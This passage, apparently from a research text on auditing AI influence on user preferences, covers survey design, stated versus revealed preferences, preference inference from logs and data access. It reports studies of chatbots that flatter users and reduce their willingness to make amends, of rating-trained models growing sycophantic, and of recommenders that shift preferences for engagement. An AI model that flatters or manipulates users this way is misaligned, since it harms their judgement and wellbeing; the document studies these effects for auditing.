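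The rotating questionnaire described earlier, in which each reader answers a random 20 of 200 items, is a good compromise. It limits how much any reader has to think about any one preference, and it also checks for reactivity if the auditor draws a fresh 20 for each reader in week twelve. About 100 of each item's 1,000 or so answers per group would then come from people who had also answered that item at the start, and the auditor can compare these with the first-time answers. There are too few repeat answers to judge a single item, but over all 200 items the margin of error on the average interaction is about 0.02, if the errors are independent. Positive and negative interactions could still cancel out in that average, so the auditor should also look for items with unusually large interactions.

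This check compares people who have all answered some questions. If the questionnaire as a whole makes people think harder about the news, repeat and first-time answers may rise together. To detect that, the auditor needs some people in each group who answer nothing before week twelve. Long-running studies can use new arrivals instead. Quick, Böhnke and colleagues (2017), in *Does involvement in a cohort study improve health and affect health inequalities?*, compared pregnant women who were joining a study in Bradford with women who had already joined it during an earlier pregnancy. Only one of six outcomes differed, with the women who had taken part before less likely to report drinking alcohol. With six outcomes, one such difference could easily be chance, and the researchers had not assigned the women at random. An auditor would do better to choose at random, from the start, which users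 answer nothing before week twelve.

Hiding the purpose of a measurement can help as well. French and colleagues cite evidence that people walk more when they wear a step counter they can read, but not when they wear a sealed one that researchers describe as a posture monitor. An auditor could place the question about being informed among others about sport and weather. Outright deception is harder to justify in an audit meant to protect people from covert influence. French and colleagues would require ethical approval and prompt disclosure whenever researchers withhold information.

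None of these procedures removes the effect of the final question. Everyone in the Solomon design answers in week twelve, and a reader who has never considered how much accuracy matters may form a view when asked. Adding a group that is never asked anything, and comparing its clicks with the others', would show whether the questions had changed behaviour. But if clicks do not depend on x₂, the auditor has only the answers, which the question may have helped to produce.

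## When stated answers and choices disagree

An auditor who has both a questionnaire and a click log will often find that the two conflict. A reader may say that crime stories barely interest them and then open three every morning. Economists use "stated preference" for what people say they want and "revealed preference" for what their choices imply they want.

Either a person's stated answers or their choices can be wrong about what they prefer. Answers can be wrong because people often don't know what drives their choices, and sometimes they know but would rather not say, like a reader embarrassed by a taste for murder trials. Choices can mislead because they can come from habit or impulse, and because they depend on what is available. If an AI assistant offers nine crime stories and a weather report, a reader who opens a crime story has revealed little about their tastes.

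### How large the disagreements are

Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as replies, likes and time spent looking, and so treat behaviour as the measure of what people want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see more like it.

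Respondents rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, and the political tweets among them 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. The comparison is not clean, because the time figures and the ratings come from different people, but it does show that the gap between stated answers and choices can depend on the subject. An auditor who averaged over all tweets would have missed the lower ratings for political ones.

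For AI writing help, people's stated preferences may be a weaker guide than their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) used descriptions of sixteen emails that differed in urgency, the effort of replying, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Fifty people who handle email at work each saw fifteen pairs and picked the email they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. Effort correlated at 0.60 with how strongly people favoured an email, while urgency had a correlation of about zero. But when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first. Weighting the factors by these rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on the choices themselves.

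Lai and colleagues overstate this by calling it a complete inversion. Participants ranked effort a close second, with an average rank of 2.18 against 2.06 for urgency. The correlations are based on sixteen emails, and the weights derived from the choices had an advantage in predicting those same choices. Participants also wrote no emails, so their "behaviour" was answers to hypothetical questions.

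Lai and colleagues suggest that wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort, and that stressful deadlines are easier to remember. They point out that urgency came up in 20% of the reasons people gave straight after a choice and in 66% of their reflections at the end. But each reflection also covered nearly three times as many themes, which accounts for most of the rise.

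In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), people tried to convey their preferences to an AI through written prompts and through choices. As few as two of a person's choices were as informative as their written prompt, and participants often picked the less accurate method.

Sometimes the auditor's measure creates the disagreement. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which people said how much qualities such as factuality and creativity mattered to them and then rated responses from 21 language models. The 1,396 people analysed did not favour responses that a text-based measure scored higher on the qualities they had called important, but they did favour responses from models that other participants considered strong on those qualities. Averaging, or a general impression of quality,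 might explain part of this match. Still, a reader who says they value informative news but skips the stories that an auditor's software scores as informative may just have a different idea of what is informative.

### Whether an old statement still holds

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 530 of the PRISM participants. In 2023, each had written a few sentences describing how they wanted an AI to behave. When the researchers showed them these statements in 2025, 92.0% agreed that their own still reflected their preferences. Their habits had changed much more, with the share who used language models daily rising from 5.3% to 32.3%.

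People's agreement with their own statements is weaker evidence of stable preferences than it looks. When they could edit the statements, 46.8% did, and the edits averaged 121 characters, about one sentence in a statement of two to five sentences. Showing people their own words also encourages them to agree, and Strandberg and colleagues' experiments showed that many people will accept even answers they never gave. A harder test would have asked people for a new description before showing them the old one.

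The participants also chatted with four models side by side without knowing which was which. A person's ratings and the amounts they said they would pay agreed on the best model 72% of the time. Explicit measures such as these agreed with behaviour (which model a person wrote to first and how much they wrote to each) only about 30–39% of the time, compared with roughly 25% by chance. Some of the disagreement is noise, since even a person's ratings and rankings from the same session agreed on the favourite only 69% of the time.

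### When ratings reward the influence

The ratings in PRISM-X also favoured sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery. Models trained on people's ratings became more sycophantic, and people rated sycophantic conversations higher even after the researchers adjusted for length. This matters for an audit because flattery can itself change people.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite (given in Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint of the same title). The two groups differed as follows on seven-point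 scales.

| Measure | Flattering minus disapproving chatbot |
|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make repairs | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the responses | +0.46 |
| Intention to use the chatbot again | +0.61 |

A developer who looked only at the last two rows would conclude that the flattering chatbot was better. Here the ratings and the intention to return agree with each other, and neither reveals that people have become less willing to make amends. (Feeling in the right is a belief, but willingness to apologise is closer to a preference.)

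The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from disapproval. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In another of their experiments, participants rated identical replies 0.64 points lower for quality when they believed the replies came from an AI rather than a person, but flattery affected their judgement about as much in both cases. So a low rating doesn't show that a system has little influence.

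### An impulsive and a reflective self

A developer who wants to serve users well can still fail by treating their behaviour as a guide to what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain this with a model in which each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self that together produce the user's behaviour.

In the model, each story from the news assistant has a probability m of hooking the reader's impulsive self, in which case the reader goes straight on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness". Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stop. After each story, the reflective self remains interested with probability k, and once it loses interest, further stories are worth nothing to it. Until then, a story is worth V on average, and the time spent reading it would have been worth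 W elsewhere.

The reflective self stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − k) stories and gains V − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the reader for an average of m/(1 − m) more, and each costs W in lost time. So the averages for a session are

stories read = 1/(1 − k) + m/(1 − m)

value = (V − W)/(1 − k) − mW/(1 − m)

The reflective self foresees all this and opens the app only if the value is positive. With V = 3 and W = 1, the model gives these results:

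| k | m | Stories read | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose readers start at five stories a session and the developer then changes the assistant so that they read eight. If the new stories hold readers' considered interest for longer (k = 0.875), the value rises from 10 to 16. If the stories are only harder to stop reading (m = 0.75), the value falls to 7. As m increases further, people get less value even though they read more, until they suddenly quit, so the developer sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

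A longer record may not help, because session length is the sum of two random waiting times, one that depends on k and one that depends on m, and swapping k and m leaves the sum's distribution unchanged. An assistant could therefore lower k from 0.8 to 0.75 and raise m from 0.75 to 0.8 without changing the pattern of session lengths, even though the value to the reader would fall from 7 to 4. This change is an unobservable direction, as defined earlier.

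A survey can remove the ambiguity. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend and comparing their answers with the time they actually spend. In this example, readers would want five stories before the swap and four after it, but would read eight both times. The survey works only if people can answer accurately.

The model does not include tastes that grow with use. If m rises over twelve weeks, the assistant may have found more moreish stories, or the reader may have become easier to hook. Only a change in the reader counts towards the influence bound, and the fixed front page described earlier can help reveal such a change.

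### Checking whether the gap is stable

An auditor doesn't have to decide whether answers or clicks are right before using both. Each is a separate channel with its own error. For the liking for sensational stories, x₁, and with both channels scaled to the same units,

answers(t) = x₁(t) + b(t) + noise

clicks(t) = x₁(t) + c(t) + noise

Embarrassment might make b negative, and impulse might make c positive. The gap between clicks and answers is c − b, plus noise. In the invented averages below, a randomly assigned comparison group stays at its starting values.

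| | Answers | Clicks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups before week one | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Assistant A, week twelve | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Assistant B, week twelve | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

With assistant A, both channels rise by 0.3. If b and c are constant, they drop out when the auditor subtracts the earlier figure from the later one, so x₁ has risen by 0.3 and A has kept to the limit of 0.5. The auditor still doesn't know whether the readers' true liking began at 0.2, 0.8 or somewhere else, but the limit doesn't depend on the starting value.

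With assistant B, the answers show no change and the clicks show a change of 0.6. B may have strengthened a habit without changing the readers' liking, or their liking may have grown by 0.6 while they became more reluctant to admit it. If the auditor can assume that b has not risen and c has not fallen, the true change lies between 0 and 0.6. The limit lies inside that range, so the auditor can't tell from these two channels whether B has kept to it.

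A stable gap doesn't prove that the errors are constant, because b and c can move together. If both had risen by 0.3, assistant A's figures would look the same even though x₁ hadn't changed. The flattery experiments show how one cause can push two measures in the same direction. Cancellation also requires an error that adds to the true value instead of multiplying it. If clicks exaggerate liking by half, a true change of 0.4 appears as 0.6 in the clicks, and the gap widens even though the only error is one of scale.

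To test for stability, the auditor can measure the gap several times before the assistant is switched on to learn how much it normally varies, then compare how much it changes in the two groups. If these changes vary between people about as much as answers to the rotating questionnaire, 1,000 people in each group again give a margin of error of about 0.1, which is small enough to detect assistant B. Estimates for individuals are much harder. Chen and colleagues found that people differ consistently in what they reward in AI responses, but that about six conversations per person were too few to estimate those differences well.

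AI systems may be able to widen such gaps over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) drew on a distinction between liking an experience and wanting to continue it. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to chat every weekday for four weeks with versions of a model that varied in how much they behaved like a friend. After the first session, participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. But sadness at ending the conversations grew by about 1.9 points a week overall, and somewhat faster with friendlier versions.

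An auditor who asked only about enjoyment would have concluded that the friendlier versions were losing their influence over participants. But sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Because sadness is also self-reported, the experiment shows two kinds of answer diverging, and is only indirect evidence about a gap between answers and behaviour.

### Which of the two should count

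When the gap between people's stated answers and their clicks is stable, both show the same change, so it makes little difference which one the limit covers. When the gap widens, as with assistant B, whether the assistant stays within the limit depends on which one is measured.

Lai and colleagues argue that developers should learn from behaviour instead of surveys. A limit based on choices would apply to what readers open in a fixed context, and assistant B would breach it. This approach is attractive because nobody has to tell readers what they really want. However, it treats impulses the same as considered decisions, and Kleinberg and colleagues use a model to show how badly that can serve people.

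Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. Assistant B would pass a limit based on reflective answers. People's views on personalisation give some support to this approach. PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of methods that use their explicit judgements at 74 out of 100, and that of methods that infer their preferences at 53. But such a limit would allow a developer to build up habits that readers regret, as long as the readers kept saying they did not want them.

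Reflective answers have biases too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets shown to each user by what the user had said they wanted, the selection became less angry and less partisan. This was almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

The remaining position treats neither the stated answers nor the clicks as authoritative. It fits the earlier redefinition of a preference state as a list of responses in different contexts, with the questionnaire as one context and the front page as another. The assistant then has to keep both within 0.5 of the baseline, and assistant B fails because the clicks moved further than that. The limit must also cap the gap between answers and clicks. Otherwise, an assistant could lower the answers by 0.5, raise the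 clicks by 0.5 and still pass, even though it had widened the gap by 1.0.

For an audit, this option seems the most defensible of the three, because the auditor doesn't have to decide whether a person's answers or choices reflect their real preferences. However, it makes the limit stricter and causes more false alarms, since noise in either the answers or the choices can look like a breach.

The limit also needs an exception for welcome changes. Suppose a reader asks the assistant to help them read less crime, and their clicks fall from 0.8 to 0.2 while their answers stay at 0.2. The assistant has closed the gap, as the reader wished, but it has moved the clicks by 0.6 and breached the limit. The limit could exempt changes that bring clicks closer to a reader's answers. Those answers should date from before week one, because the assistant may have influenced any that came later.

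## Estimating preferences from interaction logs

An auditor will often have no answers from readers from before week one, but there is usually a log of their behaviour. According to De Pasquale and colleagues, most platforms record signals such as purchases, searches and dwell time (how long someone spends on an item) rather than ratings. Logs cover months of behaviour without requiring anyone to answer questions. If a model could infer readers' preferences from this behaviour, it could even supply the missing measurement from before week one.

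A model that estimates preferences from interaction logs needs data on what the assistant offered as well as what the reader opened. A reader who never opened a story about prisons may dislike the subject or may never have been shown one. For this reason, *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) treats a missing interaction as a lack of evidence rather than a sign of dislike.

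### From choices to preferences

Earlier simulations of recommenders relied on hand-written rules for how preferences change. In their 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues proposed learning those rules from logs. In their model, each item has a list of features v, and a person's preference state θ is a list of weights on those features. The item's value to the person is θᵀv, the sum of each weight times the matching feature. The chance that the person picks an item from the set on offer is proportional to how common such items are in the set, multiplied by

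e^(β θᵀv)

where β measures how consistently the person picks what they value. The method then has four steps:

1. A neural network takes the items shown so far and the person's choices, and outputs a probability distribution over their next preference state.
2. The choice model combines that distribution with the next set of items to predict the next choice.
3. Training compares the prediction with the person's actual choice and adjusts the network. The history can affect the prediction only through θ, so the network has to express what it learns as preferences.
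4. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, a simulation lets it select the next items, draws a choice from the model, adds both to the history and repeats. The average over many runs gives the expected preferences.

A variant in the paper's appendix is even more useful for an audit. One network estimates a person's initial preferences from their later choices, and another simulates what would have followed under a different recommender, which gives an estimate of that person's own baseline. However, the training data never contain the same person under two recommenders, so the estimate can't be checked for real users.

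The method assumes that the choice model is known, an assumption Carroll and colleagues regard as almost necessary. A standard algorithm can learn the hidden changes and the measurement rule together, but by their account it requires linear dynamics and a known number of hidden variables, neither of which is likely for people.

### A test on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody knows the true preferences of real ones. Each simulated user's preference was a direction on a circle, initially near 130°. These preferences drifted towards ones that the recommender could satisfy more easily. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving them there. The data were 10,000 sequences of ten choices each, collected under a mixture of recommenders. The network predicted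 users' next preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules for how preferences changed.

Judging recommenders that were not in the data was harder. The table shows scores for users' choices under two recommenders trained for long-term engagement, one of which was penalized for shifting users' preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences used for scoring | True score | Estimated score |
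|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Current | 7.49 | 5.58 |
| No penalty | Initial | −0.08 | 1.28 |
| No penalty | Under random recommendations | −1.09 | 2.05 |
| Penalty | Current | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Penalty | Initial | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| Penalty | Under random recommendations | 4.57 | 3.88 |

Users of the unpenalised recommender got slightly negative value from their choices, as judged by their initial preferences, but the estimated value was mildly positive. The distance from the random baseline, which is the current score minus the score under random recommendations, was 8.58 but was estimated at 3.53. If the limit had been 5, this recommender would have passed comfortably on the estimate, even though its true distance exceeded the limit.

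The estimates correctly showed that the penalised recommender was the better of the two, which Carroll and colleagues emphasise, but they ranked recommenders correctly only when the difference was large. Carroll and colleagues also trained a second penalised recommender, using the learned model in place of the simulated users. On the sum of the three scores, the first penalised recommender was actually better than the second, 16.05 to 15.52, but the estimates put it behind, 14.87 to 15.15.

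A correction factor would not fix the estimates, because some are too high and others too low. For the penalised recommender, the estimated distance was 1.54, when the actual distance was 0.71. This is probably because the network was trained on data from other recommenders, so its estimates stayed close to the shifts in that data. If so, the method will underestimate influence most for the systems that influence people most. These errors occurred even under favourable conditions, with the right choice model and users who all followed the same rules.

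### Real users

Carroll and colleagues suggest that, with real users, accurate forecasts of behaviour would give some confidence in the estimated preferences. This check is weak because, as they also concede, different beliefs about a person's preferences can predict the same choices. In the simulation, the network avoided this problem because its estimates had a suitable form, bell curves around a circle. Real preferences differ in strength as well as direction, and nobody knows what form to assume for them.

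Tests on real users remain scarce. Researchers have long fitted recommender models with changing preferences to real data. A 2009 model by Yehuda Koren, for example, lets users' tastes change linearly over time, but it was built to predict ratings. Lankireddy and colleagues reviewed this kind of work and concluded that the effect of recommendations on preferences "remains unclear". *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) models preference change more realistically, for example by having people come to like what they see often, but its users are simulated too.

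*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) comes closer to the news assistant. It analyses six months of logs and 1,583 user profiles from a real news app. Readers have to state their interests when they sign up and can revise them later, but the app stores only the current version, so any revision between January and June overwrote the earlier interests. Keeping dated copies would have cost almost nothing extra, and an auditor could have compared them with preferences estimated from clicks.

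### What a long log can settle

Control theory gives a clearer idea of what logs could determine under ideal conditions. Sattar, Jedra and Dean (2024), in *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations*, analyse these equations:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = u(t)ᵀ C x(t) + v(t)

Here u(t) is the recommendation, y(t) is the person's response, and w(t) is everything else that changes the person. The recommendation appears in both equations because it changes the preference state through B and also determines which preferences the response depends on. For example, a reader's reaction to a crime story is little evidence of their interest in gardening. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of film ratings, where u is the film's features and x is the viewer's tastes.

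Substituting the first equation into the second, over and over, turns each response into a sum of terms of the form

u(t)ᵀ (C Aⁱ B) u(t−i−1)

plus noise. Each term links today's recommendation with an earlier one. The matrix in the middle describes, for example, how much a crime story from three days ago raises the response to a crime story today. The auditor knows all the recommendations, so ordinary regression can estimate these matrices. Sattar, Jedra and Dean proved that the error falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the length of the record, so halving the error takes four times as much data. (Liu and Khosravi (2025), in *Probabilistic Formulations for System Identification of Linear Dynamics with Bilinear Observation Models*, fit similar equations by maximum likelihood.)

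One person's record is still likely to be too short. A model with p features and a memory of L steps has p²L unknown numbers, which is 2,800 for ten features and 28 days. A reader who responds to ten stories a day produces 840 responses in twelve weeks. Pooling many readers would supply enough data, but only if the same A, B and C hold for all of them.

Estimating preferences becomes much harder if recommendations also change how long preferences last, as when a gripping series keeps an interest alive. In Sattar, Jedra and colleagues (2025), *Finite Sample Identification of Partially Observed Bilinear Dynamical Systems*, the error still falls at the same rate, but the number of unknowns grows exponentially with the length of the memory. With ten features and a memory of four steps, there are 14,650 unknowns, compared with 400 in the simpler model.

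### Half a unit of what?

Even unlimited data would not determine the units of x, for the same reason that clicks alone could not separate liking from responsiveness. Making x and B ten times larger and C ten times smaller leaves every predicted response the same. Suppose there is one preference, which keeps nine tenths of its strength each week, and the assistant's stories push on it equally hard every week (u = 1). From the log, we can work out that B times C is 0.02, but not the values of B and C separately.

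| Weekly push, B | Effect of the preference on responses, C | Gap after twelve weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

Both rows fit the log perfectly. The assistant stays within the limit of 0.5 in the first and exceeds it nearly threefold in the second.

The news assistant's limit is expressed in standard deviations across readers, which solves part of the problem. Rescaling all readers' preferences by the same factor multiplies both the shift and the spread between readers, so the ratio stays the same. But this measure requires the auditor to estimate every reader's starting preference. It also fails if readers differ in responsiveness, because some of the apparent variation in how much they like something actually comes from how readily they click.

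When there are several preferences, the log also does not determine how to divide the state into components. A model whose components are the sum and the difference of x₁ and x₂ fits the log just as well as one whose components are x₁ and x₂. If both preferences have shifted by 0.4, the sum-and-difference model gives shifts of 0.8 and 0, and the assistant fails a test that it should pass.

An outside measurement can determine both the units and the components. If a survey item measures x₁ in known units, the auditor can find the combination of the model's components that matches the answers and convert it to those units. An item of known value, such as a small payment offered as an alternative to a story, can also serve this purpose. Each preference that the limit covers needs its own outside measurement, and errors in that measurement carry over to the estimated shift. If the survey overstates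 liking by 50%, every distance calculated from the log will be 50% too large.

### Why an optimised feed is hard to learn from

The 1/√T result requires recommendations that are random and vary in every direction, a condition engineers call persistence of excitation. A personalised feed is designed to do the opposite, since it selects stories to suit the reader.

Suppose that the assistant shows crime stories in proportion to the reader's liking for them, so that u(t) = 0.5 x(t). The liking then follows

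x(t+1) = (A + 0.5B) x(t)

and the log reveals only the number in brackets. If it is 0.95 and the liking starts at 2.0, all of these explanations fit equally well:

| Natural carry-over, A | Push per unit of stories, B | Liking in week twelve | Baseline without the stories | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 0.85 | 0.2 | 1.08 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

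This ambiguity remains even if the auditor knows the units. A narrow feed can also make a preference unobservable. If the assistant stops showing gardening stories, it stops producing evidence about the reader's interest in gardening.

Showing some stories at random would separate A from B, since their effect can't be confused with that of the reader's own liking. But if the random part of the feed varies a tenth as much, the auditor needs a record a hundred times as long for the same accuracy. Data from many different recommenders would help in the same way, and Carroll and colleagues expected real platforms to have it. An auditor could also insert stories chosen for what they reveal, at the risk of changing the reader's preferences. The log must include both the random and the inserted stories. The recommendation logs in *When Exposure Is Not Attention* do not cover every story that readers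 could have seen in the app, so some of the input is missing.

### Preferences and planning

The problem of units hardly matters for a system that only has to serve someone's preferences, because rescaling doesn't change which options the person prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, then describe a deeper problem. Behaviour depends on what a person wants and on their planner, the paper's term for how they turn wants into actions, including all their biases and lapses. Even knowing how someone would act in every situation is not enough to determine the two separately.

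For any behaviour and any preferences, some planner produces that behaviour from those preferences. A reader who always opens crime stories may value them most and choose perfectly, may have no preferences and act from fixed habit, or may value crime stories least and always choose what they value least.

Scientists usually deal with such cases by favouring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. The three extreme explanations are among the simplest, since they need little beyond a description of the behaviour, while a realistic account of a person's biases is long. The realistic account also has a mirror image, with preferences and planner both reversed, that is about equally simple. (This part of the argument is not fully formal, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it.)

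An auditor can rule out the possibility that a reader chooses what they like least, but more plausible alternatives are harder to rule out. Suppose a reader values a crime story 1.0 more than a serious one, and β, the consistency of their choices, is 1. They pick the crime story 73% of the time at first and 88% of the time twelve weeks later. The difference in value may have grown to 2.0, a shift of twice the limit. Alternatively, β may have risen to 2 while the reader's preferences stayed the same, or the reader may have begun to notice crime stories more. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users varied in β, but the researchers gave the method information about how it varied.

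Methods for inferring preferences from behaviour avoid the problem by adding assumptions. Many assume that people choose better options more often, with random errors. Others allow for a particular bias, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate it together with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann call the necessary assumptions normative, because no observation of the person's behaviour could establish them. They see some hope in the fact that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. For example, if someone sets a thirty-minute timer and then reads for two hours, most people would not conclude that they wanted to read for two hours.

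An audit can rely on a weaker assumption than a system that has to learn what people want. If readers have the same planners as before and face the same choices with the same beliefs and attention, a change in their behaviour means that their preferences have changed. The auditor can conclude this without knowing the planner, though the size of the change still depends on it. The assumption that planners stay the same is doubtful, because an assistant that starts the next story automatically may weaken readers' self-control without changing what they value. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest counting it as manipulation when a system pushes people towards situations in which they choose badly by their own preferences. A limit on preference shifts would not cover this kind of manipulation.

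### Users who train their feeds

People also act on what they think the software will do with their clicks. Someone may skip a song they enjoy because they don't want fifty more like it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested how common this is with a music player they had built, and analysed data from 657 people. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and told the rest nothing new. The player actually chose every song at random.

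Participants told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told about listening time. Separately, the half of participants who expected personal recommendations at the end rated 3.6 more songs than the others, skipped more songs within five seconds and spent less time on each. The instructions did not mention skipping, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain all of these differences. When Cen and colleagues asked participants about the services they used in daily life, nearly half described behaving strategically on them. Some used private browsing to hide activity from the algorithm, or kept separate accounts for different moods.

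The link g between preferences and clicks therefore depends on what users believe about the recommender. If users find out that the news assistant now learns from reading time, their clicks may change overnight while their preferences stay the same. Random assignment doesn't remove this error. Readers with a personalised assistant have a reason to avoid clicking on guilty pleasures, but readers who know their stories are random don't, so the two groups could click differently even with identical preferences. The fixed front page described earlier would help, provided the auditor tells both groups that their choices on it won't affect what they see later.

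In an experiment, telling people which signal mattered had a large effect on likes and dislikes but no clear effect on average listening time. This suggests that deliberate feedback is easier to distort strategically than time spent, though five minutes in an experiment is weak evidence about months of use.

### Transcripts of conversations

A chatbot's log is a transcript, which contains far more information than clicks do because people describe their situation and often give reasons. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, led the largest study so far of influence in such transcripts, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The study analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over decisions that depend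 on their values.

A smaller model filtered out irrelevant conversations and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three kinds, occurring in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in some areas, occurring in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

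These figures describe potential harm because the transcripts seldom show what people valued or what they did next. In the state-space model, a transcript records the input very well but the output poorly. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm where users returned to the same conversation and described it. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had acted in ways that seemed contrary to their values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted for them and immediately regretted it.

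Sharma and colleagues detected no case in which a user's value judgements had actually become distorted, the category closest to a change in preferences. This is very weak evidence that such distortion doesn't happen. The method depends on users recognising the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation, and a person whose values have shifted may see nothing to regret. The researchers make this point themselves. They also analysed each conversation separately, for privacy reasons, so they could not have detected a change that built up over twelve weeks of conversations.

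Users' ratings would not have supplied the missing information, because in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more approval than average. The share of such conversations also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the people giving ratings may have changed over that time, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

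Linking each user's conversations over several months would show whether users change how they describe their priorities. It would also be much more intrusive, and it would not provide a baseline. For now, transcripts are better for checking what a system does, such as how often it gives moral verdicts, than for checking how much its users' preferences have changed.

### Who can get the logs

In both studies of real users, the company controlled the data. Only authorised staff could see the news app's raw logs. Sharma and colleagues worked through a tool that gives researchers summaries of groups of conversations, and two of the four authors worked for the company whose product they studied. An outside auditor would usually depend on the audited company for the logs.

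Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives regulators and some researchers a legal right to request data from very large online platforms and search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. Regulators can demand data to check whether a company is complying with the Act. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for non-public data if they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as effects on elections, public health or minors, or the measures that companies take against those risks. The company can ask the regulator to amend a request if supplying the data would expose trade secrets or create a security problem.

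An audit of the news assistant might fit under this heading if the assistant belonged to a designated service. A smaller app, or a chatbot outside any designated service, would not be covered. Auditors can also get data from users, who are entitled under EU data protection law to a copy of their personal data and can pass it on. Users can also install software that records what they see, as the Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' study did. But volunteers may differ from other users, and few will sign up before they start using a product.

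Either kind of access covers only recorded data. If an app overwrites its readers' stated interests or doesn't log the stories they ignored, a later request can't recover that information. A limit on influence should therefore specify which records the company must keep, starting before the first user is exposed.

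## Telling a changed preference from a changed belief or changed attention

Even a complete record of behaviour doesn't show why it changed. Suppose an auditor looks at mornings when the news assistant offered one sensational story and one serious story. In week one, readers open the sensational story 50% of the time. By week twelve they open it 70% of the time, while a randomly assigned comparison group is still at 50%. The assistant evidently caused the increase, but readers may like sensational stories more, they may trust them more, or they may have stopped noticing the serious ones.

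A small invented model shows that all three explanations fit. Let s be the reader's liking for sensation, w the weight they put on accuracy, and p the probability they give to a story being accurate. The advantage of the sensational story is then

x = s + w (p_sensational − p_serious)

and a reader who notices both stories opens the sensational one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At the start s is 1.0, w is 2, and the reader thinks the sensational story has a 40% chance of being accurate and the serious one 90%. That gives x = 1.0 + 2 × (0.4 − 0.9) = 0, and a probability of 50%. A probability of 70% requires x to be ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. There are several ways to get there:

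- The reader's liking for sensation rises by 0.85, from 1.0 to 1.85.
- The liking stays the same, but the reader now gives the sensational story an 82% chance of being accurate. The rise of 0.42, times the weight of 2, adds about 0.85.
- Liking and beliefs stay the same, but the reader notices the serious story on only 60% of mornings. On those mornings they choose the sensational story half the time, and on the others they open the only story they noticed: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7.

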